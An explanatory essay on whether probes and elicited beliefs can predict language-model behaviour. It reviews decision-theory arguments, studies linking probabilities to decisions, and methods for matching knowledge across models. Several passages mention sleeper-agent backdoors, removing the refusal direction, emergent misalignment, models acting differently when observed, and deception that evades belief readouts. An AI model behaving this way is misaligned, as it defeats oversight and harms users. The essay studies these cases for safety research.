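# Language models with the same knowledge but different behaviour, and what they show about predicting behaviour from beliefs

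## What it means to predict a model's behaviour from its beliefs

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that developers have trained further to hold a conversation. Interpretability research tries to explain what these programs are doing, often by examining the numbers inside them. Some of it tries to find out what a model believes, meaning which statements it treats as true. Safety is a large part of the motive, because developers who knew a model's beliefs might be able to foresee what it would do and step in before it did harm.

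Some models seem to know the same things as ordinary models but behave very differently, sometimes dangerously. They are a problem for the hope that we can predict a model's behaviour from its beliefs. How serious the problem is depends on exactly what we hope for and on what "belief" means for a program.

### How developers train a model and how researchers read it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The cat sat on the", for example, a good model gives "mat" a far higher probability than "aardvark". To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

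*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes the two main phases of training for non-specialists. In pretraining, developers give the model the opening of an existing text, compare its prediction with the actual continuation, and adjust its internal settings (weights) to improve the prediction. After a vast number of repetitions, the model continues text very well but is still poor at conversation. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, and it can be used for good or bad ends. For a chat assistant, people or other AI systems rate possible answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

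A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing input, change from text to text. At each layer, every token has a long list of these numbers. Researchers look in these lists for directions, which are fixed patterns whose strength tracks one property, such as harmfulness. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an early and very simple case. Radford and colleagues had trained a small model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. One of the 4,096 numbers in its internal state predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. By holding that number at its maximum or minimum, the researchers could control whether the model wrote praise or complaint.

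A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property. To build a truth probe, they run statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" through the model, record the activations for each statement, and label them true or false. They train the probe on only these activations and labels, not the sentences. If it then classifies new statements correctly, the activations must carry some information that correlates with truth.

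A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes on its activations could tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a powerful probe might in principle recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) reports that when researchers change the activation pattern for a black tile on a given square to the pattern for a white one, the model's next moves suit the altered board better than the real one. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than the probe's accuracy is.

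### Belief and factual knowledge

A belief here is a state in which the model treats a statement as true, as measured by its answers, its answer probabilities or its internal activity. This definition implies nothing about whether the model is conscious. For researchers who want to avoid arguments about machine minds, Chalmers recommends a similar concept, "generalized propositional attitudes", which is broad enough to include a thermostat that represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. In a separate talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he uses the terms quasi-belief and quasi-desire.

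Chalmers also separates active beliefs from available ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, available beliefs would be stored in the weights and active ones would be in the activations. A truth probe therefore samples what is active while the model reads a particular sentence. A long quiz gives a better idea of the model's available beliefs.

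Truth probes have a mixed record. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, review it against four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for calling an internal state a belief. The state should usually be true where one would expect the system to be right (accuracy), fit with the system's other beliefs (coherence), occur across subject areas (uniformity) and help to produce the output (use). A well-known early probe by Azaria and Mitchell failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on negated sentences, so it had not been detecting truth in general. Marks and Tegmark later found a clearer and more general pattern in larger models. Bürger and colleagues think there are two directions, one for truth itself and another that also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. The evidence is least settled for use,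 the condition that matters most for predicting behaviour.

Andreas concludes that beliefs belong to the author whom a model is imitating in a given text, and that the model as a whole has none. He invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of propositions, the second believed another, and the third believed both sets, including their contradictions. He then trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Of the articles the network produced, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. By the fifth statement of an article, a linear probe could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for the first kind, it produced that author's propositions 89% of the time.

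A toy network cannot settle this for a modern chat assistant, because fine-tuning has given the assistant a much steadier character. But it does show why a single answer is weak evidence of what a model has learned. A model playing a flat-earther will say that the earth is flat, even if it has learned otherwise. Factual knowledge therefore means what a model gets right about the world on neutral questions, regardless of what it says elsewhere. To compare two models' factual knowledge, researchers ask both the same questions in the same setting.

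### Why a belief alone does not produce an act

The idea that action needs both a belief and a desire is old. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. We can use reason to work out how to get something, but a passion has to make us want it. Donald Davidson gave the idea its standard modern form in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). He argued that a person's reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes that the switch will provide it.

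Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) opens with the concept of a system whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett calls treating a system this way the intentional stance. People can describe even a thermometer in these terms, but according to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), philosophers of Dennett's school hold that the ascription counts only when it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

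Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Neither definition specifies what those beliefs or desires are, so we can't predict an action from a belief without also knowing the agent's desires.

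Decision theory makes the same point with numbers. Let P(o | a) be the probability that an agent gives to outcome o if it takes act a, and let U(o) be how much it wants that outcome. The value of the act is then

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes, and the agent takes the act with the highest value. The probabilities are its beliefs and the U's are its desires. Now take a second agent with exactly the same probabilities and reverse the sign of every U. Every V changes sign too, so the act that the first agent ranked best is the one that the second ranks worst.

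Suppose a user asks two models for a cleaning tip, and both assign a 95% probability to the claim that mixing bleach with ammonia would poison the user. A poisoned user has a utility of −1 for the first model and +1 for the second, and every other outcome has a utility of 0 for both. Recommending the mixture then has an expected utility of −0.95 for the first model and +0.95 for the second, while warning against it has an expected utility of 0 for both. The first model therefore warns the user and the second recommends the mixture, although a perfect truth probe would find no difference between them on the chemistry. The example applies even if language models don't calculate expected utilities, as long as their output depends on something besides what they treat as true.

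Predicting a model's behaviour from its beliefs also requires knowing its dispositions. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, given what the model believes. The word is more cautious than "desire", because a model that always refuses a certain kind of request has a disposition to refuse, whether or not it has anything worth calling a wish.

### A strong claim and a weak one

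Belief-based prediction means forecasting what a model will do from its recovered beliefs alone. The strong claim is that a model's behaviour can be predicted from a sufficiently complete record of its beliefs alone. The weak claim is that recovered beliefs help predict the model's behaviour once its aims are known.

Hardly any philosopher in this debate would accept the strong claim. Chalmers certainly would not, because his propositional interpretability, which explains AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, includes goals as well as beliefs. He notes that believing lenders often deny loans to some group of people is very different from having this as a goal. His long-term ambition is a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, adopts the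 goal of making that move, and makes it. The prediction depends on the goal of winning, since a player who wanted to let a child win would treat the same judgement as a reason to avoid the move.

The strong claim, that beliefs alone are enough to predict a model's behaviour, can seem plausible because researchers have better tools for measuring beliefs than goals. Chalmers observes that existing work pays little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge. He also notes that probing has no obvious extension to goals, because training a probe requires labelled examples and nobody has an independent list of a model's goals. A developer with a good truth probe and nothing comparable for goals will in practice predict behaviour from beliefs and assume that the model has the goals of an ordinary helpful assistant. As long as the models studied have all had similar fine-tuning, this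 assumption may do no harm, and the predictions may seem to come from beliefs alone.

There is at least suggestive evidence for the weak claim. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. The researchers had changed one belief and left the disposition to help travellers alone, and the advice changed as the belief-desire account predicts. But the edit was fragile, since the model did not supply the Eiffel Tower when given "Rome has a tower called".

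Interpretationists, by contrast, hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it is rational and has them (Lederman and Mahowald 2024, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*). On this view a system can't have beliefs without desires and intentions, so an interpretationist would not accept the strong claim. Lederman and Mahowald think the view gives some reason to attribute all three to language models. Goldstein and Levinstein, who are more hesitant, find good evidence that models represent the world internally, but consider the evidence for stable dispositions to act inconclusive, because slightly rewording a question can change what a model does. They suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own aims, or that one steady aim, such as pleasing the user, may explain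 all the variation, with what the model says differing from what it believes. If each conversation does produce a separate agent, even the weak claim becomes hard to apply, because we would have to discover the agent's aims anew each time.

Interpretationism also risks circularity. Someone who sees a model give dangerous advice can always adjust the beliefs they ascribe to it until the advice makes sense. Those beliefs may explain the advice fairly well, but they were not used to predict it. A test of belief-based prediction has to measure beliefs separately from the behaviour it predicts, which is why neutral factual questions and internal activity are so important.

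Friedman and Duede doubt that research should begin by looking inside a model, which they compare, borrowing from neuroscience, to trying to discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They mainly object that probes cannot separate belief from acceptance, which means treating something as settled for practical purposes without necessarily believing it. A lawyer, for example, may accept her client's innocence for the length of a trial. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the stakes and the setting, because acceptance shifts with them and belief should not. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to first observe models across many kinds of conversation, varying the training, the prompts, the available tools and the preceding text, and to use internal methods in support.

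Friedman and Duede are right that a probe result means little until someone has checked it against behaviour. But observing behaviour also has limits, because a model that behaves well in every conversation the testers think of may still behave badly in another. Friedman and Duede acknowledge part of this problem when they mention models that behave differently once they detect an observer.

### What the search for latent knowledge needs

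Eliciting latent knowledge is a research programme that the non-profit Alignment Research Center set out in 2021. Its standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The system may have internal information that the diamond is gone, while the people watching the screen see nothing wrong. The aim is to find ways to make a model report what it knows in such cases, even when a false report would look better to the people judging it.

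This resembles belief-based prediction but may require much less. In the notation above, predicting what the system will do requires both P and U. An overseer deciding whether to approve a plan needs only P(o | a) for that plan, which is what the system expects to happen if the plan goes ahead. The overseer uses their own preferences in place of U. If the system expects the diamond to disappear, the overseer rejects the plan without having to work out whether the system would have chosen it or why.

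The programme could still succeed if the strong claim is false, but it would then need the readout of beliefs to stay accurate in a model with bad aims, and the overseer to see the plan before the system carries it out. A chat model that answers a stranger's question immediately does not meet the second condition unless someone has placed a check between the model and the user.

### Matched pairs

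If beliefs are enough to predict behaviour, then two models with the same beliefs must behave alike in the same situation. One clear exception refutes the claim in its general form. A matched pair is two models, or one model in two conditions, that perform alike on tests of knowledge but act differently. Such a pair is at least a candidate for an exception.

Two models that test alike may still have different beliefs. No test covers everything, and two models with equal scores may get different questions right, so the quality of a pair depends on how we measure whether the models know the same things. Factual questions also leave out what a model treats as true about itself, or about right and wrong, so a defender of the strong claim can look there for a difference in beliefs. A language model picks its tokens partly at random and can answer the same question in different ways, so two models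 act differently only if they differ in how often they do something over many attempts.

A matched pair of models, with the same knowledge but different behaviour, doesn't refute the weak claim that beliefs help predict behaviour. Beliefs could improve predictions across most models and situations, which statistical tests can check, even if they don't distinguish the two models in a pair.

Three kinds of altered model are the leading candidates for models that keep the original's knowledge but behave differently. The first is a sleeper agent, a model trained with a backdoor, so that it behaves well until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the input, and then acts harmfully. The second is a chat model from which researchers have removed the refusal direction, a direction in the activations without which many chat models stop refusing harmful requests. The third is a model with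 emergent misalignment, which means that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, such as bad medical advice, has made it behave harmfully across a broad range of subjects, including ones the dataset never mentioned.

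## When inferred beliefs do predict what a model does

The weak claim is that recovered beliefs help to predict a model's behaviour once we know its aims, and there is better evidence for it than the fragile Eiffel Tower edit. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put the same cases to nine models in sixteen ways and tested whether one number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers. For the most capable models it could, often very well. But the predictions also depended on how each model turns a belief into a choice, which the researchers had to get from the model's past choices or from the instructions in the prompt.

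### One case, sixteen questions

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases from each of three domains. Each case gives the model some information and hides one yes-or-no fact. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the hidden fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second domain is Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The model reads a transcript from the viewpoint of a player who isn't a werewolf, and the hidden fact is whether another named player is a werewolf. In the scientific domain, the model reads the materials for two versions of a survey experiment and forecasts which version produced the higher average response. In one pair, some participants read an upbeat article about the stock market and others read about mobile networks, and then everyone rated how blue-collar workers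 had fared that year.

Three of the sixteen questions ask how likely the hidden fact is. The model answers one with a number, one with a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by choosing among five ranges. The other thirteen ask for a decision. One of these asks only whether to act, for example whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve also specify when acting is worthwhile, using three framings with four versions each. A prompt might set a threshold, such as screening anyone with at least a 20% chance of disease, state that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offer a bet that wins four points if the patient is sick and loses one otherwise.

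These three prompts should lead to the same choice. If p is the probability of disease, the bet has an expected gain of 4p − (1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.2. A bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking when p is above 1/(r + 1). For r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, the thresholds are 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that chooses differently across the three prompts is therefore responding to the wording, or to something like a dislike of gambling.

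### From a belief to a choice

Smolin and Wilder assume that for each case the model has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, its degree of belief that the answer to the yes-or-no question is yes. They can't observe z, so they infer it from the model's answers. For a yes-or-no decision, let a = 1 mean that the model acts, for example by recommending screening. The formula is

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z).

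Pr(a = 1 | z) is the probability that the model acts, given its belief z. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5, negative below that and positive above it. The slope β measures how strongly the choice depends on the belief. When β is large, the model goes from almost never acting to almost always acting over a narrow range of z. The model's decision threshold is the z at which it acts half the time. This happens when logit(z) = −α/β, so for a given β, changing the constant α moves the threshold up or down.

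In the main analysis, the researchers fit a separate α and β to each decision question for each model and domain. They set the scale of z using the model's numerical probability reports, which they assume vary randomly around z.

The test means little unless the formula is simple. If each question could have any curve, a single number could in principle encode arbitrary behaviour, and calling it a belief would add nothing. Smolin and Wilder took their restrictions from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which works out what must hold if a roughly rational agent really has the beliefs it reports. First, its decisions should reveal nothing about the true answer beyond what the reported belief reveals. Second, its choices should shift consistently in one direction as the belief rises. Yamin and colleagues tried four models on four medical tasks, and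 all sixteen combinations failed the first condition. The models' decisions reflected some information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Only one combination clearly violated the second condition.

Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves and a version with two hidden numbers per case, but neither predicted noticeably better. For these models and tasks, one hidden number was enough to capture what varied from case to case.

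### How accurate the predictions were

The researchers set aside about a fifth of the cases for testing and fitted the formula on the rest. For each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood questions alone and predicted the thirteen decisions. Then they did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions and predicting the likelihood answers. This avoids much of the circularity that threatens interpretationism, because the predicted answers weren't used to infer the belief.

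For the highly capable models, the concordance index was about 0.8 to 0.95. This is the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for, was about 60 to 90%. Less capable models scored much lower on both measures, and scores broadly followed the models' ranking on a general capability index. The weaker models tended to act more often as z rose, but noisily, whereas the strongest came close to never acting below a threshold and always acting above it.

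A harder test is whether the predictions survive a change of question. For this Smolin and Wilder used a version of the formula in which all the framings share one α and one β:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)].

Here τ is the threshold the instructions imply, such as 0.2 for the four-to-one bet. They fitted this version on two framings and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and then changed both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked the cases almost perfectly, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The predictions were noticeably worse for less capable models, and they also lost some accuracy when the observer inferred beliefs from the likelihood questions alone and Werewolf was the unseen domain.

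A developer might not need all sixteen questions. For the best models, the reported numerical probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds the researchers plotted, also acted close to the thresholds in its instructions. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the same choice was presented as a bet.

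Beliefs also varied between runs of the same model. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Beliefs inferred from one run still helped to predict decisions in another, but beliefs from the same run usually predicted them better, sometimes much better. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish the beliefs of a single run from those of the underlying model.

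### What the belief leaves out

Although z varies with the patient, it contains no information about what the model does with sick patients. The parameters α and β describe that disposition, and an observer can't infer them from z. The observer can instead fit them to the model's past choices or, when the prompt specifies a threshold, get part of the disposition from the instructions.

Suppose three models read the same patient's profile and all have z = 0.3, so logit(z) is about −0.85. The numbers in this example are made up for illustration.

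- The even-handed model has β = 4 and a threshold of 0.5, which makes α = 0. The right-hand side of the formula is about −3.4, so the model recommends screening with a probability of about 0.03.
- The cautious model also has β = 4, but its threshold is 0.2, which makes α about 5.5. The right-hand side is about 2.2, and the probability is about 0.90.
- The reversed model has α = 0 and β = −4. The right-hand side is about 3.4, and the probability is about 0.97.

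On this patient the cautious model and the reversed model behave much the same, although the first recommends screening to catch the disease early and the second recommends it for people it believes are healthy. For a patient with z = 0.8, the cautious and even-handed models would almost certainly recommend screening, but the reversed model would do so with a probability of only about 0.004. To find out which kind of model they have, observers need to see its choices across a range of beliefs, including cases where a bad choice would do real harm.

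Smolin and Wilder's main analysis excludes the reversed model because it requires β to be positive. This restriction makes sense for ordinary assistants, and anyone who suspected a reversal could drop it. Under the restriction, though, the best fit to the reversed model's choices would have a β close to 0, and its beliefs would wrongly appear to have little to do with its behaviour. The conditions of Yamin and colleagues don't restrict direction, so the reversed model could easily pass them and count as a coherent agent with unusual preferences. That coherence would make the model easier to predict, but it would not show whether the model's aims are good.

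Real models differ in this way too, though less dramatically. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) examined why ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had identified only about 48% of the emergencies in an earlier study while wrongly referring about 10% of the other cases. They tested several models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly runs the service. All of them were very good at ranking cases by how likely they were to need emergency care. But without instructions about priorities, the other model families caught 94 to 100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates between 12% and 28%. Much of the difference seems to come from how the systems weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral. When the prompt said to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times worse, the share that GPT-5-mini caught rose by roughly half. Weighting can't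 explain all of the difference, because the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers also couldn't rerun the original service, which is no longer available.

If a model's disposition were stable, an observer could measure it on one task and use it to predict behaviour on others. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared six models on flying a drone, triaging patients and investing money. For each model they fitted a curve relating perceived risk to the boldness of its decisions. Five of the models kept the same order of caution on all three tasks, as measured by the curve's overall position, which plays much the same role as α. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest on the drone task and the most cautious on the other two. The order of the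 models' slopes, which correspond to β, was not stable across tasks. This evidence is encouraging but thin, partly because the models rated the danger of a drone flight only after finishing it, when the rating could reflect how the flight had gone.

Asking a model about its disposition works much less well than asking for a probability. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the probabilities that four models stated to estimate the costs that best explained the models' medical decisions. These costs matched between 61% and 82% of the decisions, depending on the model, although they were estimated from those same decisions. The costs the models gave when asked about the task in general matched only 24% to 58%.

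Yamin and colleagues also found that belief and disposition are hard to change separately. They gave the models accurate probabilities, which should have corrected the models' beliefs without changing their dispositions. Predictions based on that assumption had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvement (−0.26). When the predictions also allowed for a change in disposition, the correlation rose to 0.75. Seeing an explicit probability had made the models better informed and also less inclined to defer the diagnosis.

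### Where the evidence stops

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models as their developers had released them: DeepSeek V3.2, three sizes of Gemma 3, GLM-5, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and two versions of GPT-5.6. The results support the weak claim for ordinary models, but leave open whether the method would work on a sleeper agent, a model without its refusal direction or a model with emergent misalignment. An observer who fitted α and β to the original model and applied them to the altered version would be assuming that the alteration had not changed the disposition. Refitting them to the altered model would help only if the observed choices included the harmful kind, which for a sleeper agent means choices made with the trigger present.

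Yamin and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests could not rule out deception by a sufficiently sophisticated agent. The scale of z comes from the model's own reports, so a model that consistently skewed the probabilities it reported, and made choices to match them, would appear to have different beliefs.

Each of Smolin and Wilder's questions also calls for a single decision, whereas many harmful acts would take several steps. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a small maze, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before the model began to reason, probes on its activations identified with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Yet when the researchers estimated its preferences from its past moves, they could predict only 29% of its new moves if it had to move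 without reasoning, and 45% if it reasoned first. Guessing among the four possible moves would get 25%. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. The preference estimates accounted for only one step ahead, which may explain some of the failure, but the same method predicted an optimal planner's moves considerably better.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test on altered models, though the alteration was harmless. It fine-tuned six small models to choose whichever act had the lower expected cost. The training examples reused each model's own earlier probabilities, which was meant to change the decision rule without changing the beliefs. Before fine-tuning, when the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions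 contradicted the probability they had stated in the same response. After learning to write out the calculation, three of the larger models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when the framing was one they had trained on. Fine-tuning for short answers also reduced how much probabilities shifted when payoffs appeared, from 0.16–0.24 to 0.02–0.12 beyond random variation.

So developers can fine-tune a model to change how it acts on its beliefs while trying to keep those beliefs fixed. But Yamin and colleagues measured only the probabilities that the models gave for events such as a student dropping out, and did not check whether the models had lost any other knowledge.

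## How to check that two models know the same things

Yamin and colleagues could have checked whether fine-tuning made each model lose knowledge by giving it the same quiz before and after. Quiz scores are a good start, but a score can stay the same when the individual answers change, and it can fall even though the model still has the knowledge. Researchers can also measure the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, train truth probes on its activations, and test how firmly it holds to a claim. These methods can give conflicting results for the same model.

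### Knowledge benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers. MMLU, a common benchmark for general knowledge, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, used MMLU for this check. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking or sports, with some answers much more wrong than others. The MMLU scores barely changed. Some models trained on trivia dropped slightly, to 68.9%, but the drop did not depend on how wrong the training answers were.

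Whether a small drop means anything depends on the number of questions. If a model gets a proportion p of n questions right, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 1,000 questions and 70% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about two standard errors either way, or roughly 67% to 73%. If two such models took separate quizzes of this size, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 2 points, so a gap of less than 4 points could easily be chance. For two quizzes as long as MMLU, that threshold is about 1.1 points.

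Giving both models the same questions allows a better comparison. Let b be the number of questions that only the original model gets right, and c the number that only the altered model gets right. The difference between their scores is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose that both models get 700 out of 1,000 questions right. If b and c are both 10, the standard error is about 0.45 points. If they are both 200, it is 2 points, and only one of the models is right on 400 questions, although the totals are identical. An altered model could lose 50 facts about chemistry, gain 50 about history and keep the same score. Researchers should therefore publish b and c as well as the totals. If the models pick their answers partly at random, it also helps to run the original model twice to see how many of its answers change by chance.

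A short quiz can miss a real loss of knowledge, so two models may not match even if the difference in their scores could be chance. It's better to decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable. Suppose the limit is 2 points, and the altered model scores half a point lower with a standard error of 1 point. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 1.5, so the true loss could still exceed the limit.

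A broad average can also hide a serious loss in one area. If a model fell from 70% accuracy to chance level in one of 57 equally large subjects, its average would fall by only 0.8 points. That subject might be the one that matters for the behaviour being studied.

### Hidden capabilities

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model with a lower score has lost the knowledge. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) showed how this assumption can fail in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They trained small networks to count how often a given letter occurred in a string, with a lot of practice on "a" and sometimes very little on "b". Then they fine-tuned the networks to count only b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a network could answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one.

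Networks with little practice on b's seem to have learned this shortcut. They soon became bad at the original task of counting a's, but a probe could often still recover the number of a's from their activations. When the fine-tuning had made small adjustments to the weights, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the original ability and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues call such a small added change a wrapper.

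They also tested small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to avoid plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. In one case, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% after 30 training steps. A model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31%. This comparison is needed because retraining can teach a new ability as well as revive an old one.

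These were toy tasks and very small models, but later studies of larger models mostly agree. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, Prakash and colleagues found that the same components of a model keep track of which object has which property before and after fine-tuning. But Nguyen and colleagues found that the way a model computes refusals depends on the training method, so fine-tuning does change some of a model's mechanisms.

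### Probabilities on multiple-choice answers

A benchmark usually records only whether the model's top answer was right. Researchers can instead measure the probability the model gives each option, and compare a true option with a false one by calculating P(true) / (P(true) + P(false)). Models with values of 0.95 and 0.55 would both get the question right, but the second is much closer to changing its answer. Probabilities can therefore show that fine-tuning has weakened a belief before the benchmark score changes.

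The format of the questions makes a large difference. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had their fine-tuned models write their own answers to new questions, the answers were about as wrong as the ones the models had trained on. But when given a choice between answers, the same models still put more probability on the true one. Someone who used only open-ended questions could have concluded that the models had lost knowledge they still seemed to have when tested with multiple-choice questions.

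A token's probability also reflects more than belief in a fact. It can change with the wording of the question, the order of the options or an earlier instruction, so both models need identical prompts. Fine-tuning may also make a model more or less confident about everything. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in several models, token probabilities tracked whether an answer was right, once they were corrected for general over- or underconfidence. The confidence the models expressed in words better predicted whether they would answer or abstain.

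### Truth probes

A truth probe takes the activations for a statement and produces a score, which is higher for statements that it classifies as more likely to be true. The raw score has no natural zero or unit, and fine-tuning can shift all of a model's scores together. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, therefore calibrate the probe separately for each model. Let s(x) be the raw score of statement x, and let μ_F and μ_T be the mean scores of statements known to be false and true. The calibrated score is

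c(x) = (s(x) − μ_F) / (μ_T − μ_F).

The average false statement now scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Suppose the means are −2 and 3 in the original model, and a false claim has a raw score of −1. Its calibrated score is 0.2. After fine-tuning, the means are −1 and 4 and the claim's raw score is 1, so its calibrated score is 0.4. The raw score rose by 2. Half of that matches the rise in both means, and the other half moved the claim a fifth of the way from the average false statement to the average true one.

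Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 characters from the past, using 300 example answers for each. They then used the probe to test false statements that people of the character's time believed, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. The models took on their characters almost perfectly, yet the probe's calibrated scores for these statements rose by only 0.05 on average.

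For a single fact with a true and a false version, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues use a normalised margin:

m = (mean(true) − mean(false)) / σ_control.

The margin is the mean probe score for several statements of the true version of a fact, minus the mean for several statements of the false version, divided by σ_control, the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated control prompts. If the means are 3 and 1 and the standard deviation is 0.8, the margin is 2.5. Dividing by the standard deviation makes margins comparable across facts. Models fine-tuned to misstate recent events all gave the false version in their answers. In some, the margin stayed well above zero, which suggests that the model still represented the true version as true. A margin near or below zero suggests that the false version had replaced it.

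Both formulas cancel out any change that shifts or stretches all the scores equally, but they don't work if the probe no longer separates true statements from false ones, because μ_T − μ_F is then close to zero and tiny differences in raw scores become very large differences in calibrated scores. Researchers can check for this with the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing.

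### Why a probe may track plausibility

True statements are usually more likely to appear in text than false ones, so a probe trained on ordinary examples may learn to detect likely text rather than truth. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and one of their results suggests it. After fine-tuning, the historical falsehoods had an average calibrated score of 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before. The score may have been nearly this high already because claims that educated people once believed sound more plausible than ordinary falsehoods.

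Probes that track likelihood instead of belief are a serious problem when comparing a model with its altered copy. Fine-tuning on false claims makes the model more likely to produce them, so such a probe would show a change in belief even if there had been none.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests that separate truth from three things that often go with it. To separate it from likelihood, they gave models a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, followed by examples of questions with false answers, which made a false answer to the next question more likely than a true one. To separate truth from a character's beliefs, they asked the model to play someone who privately believed, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13. To separate it from obedience, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks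 the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All eight of the earlier probes they tried failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe passed them all, after training on simple facts that included answers at odds with the instructions.

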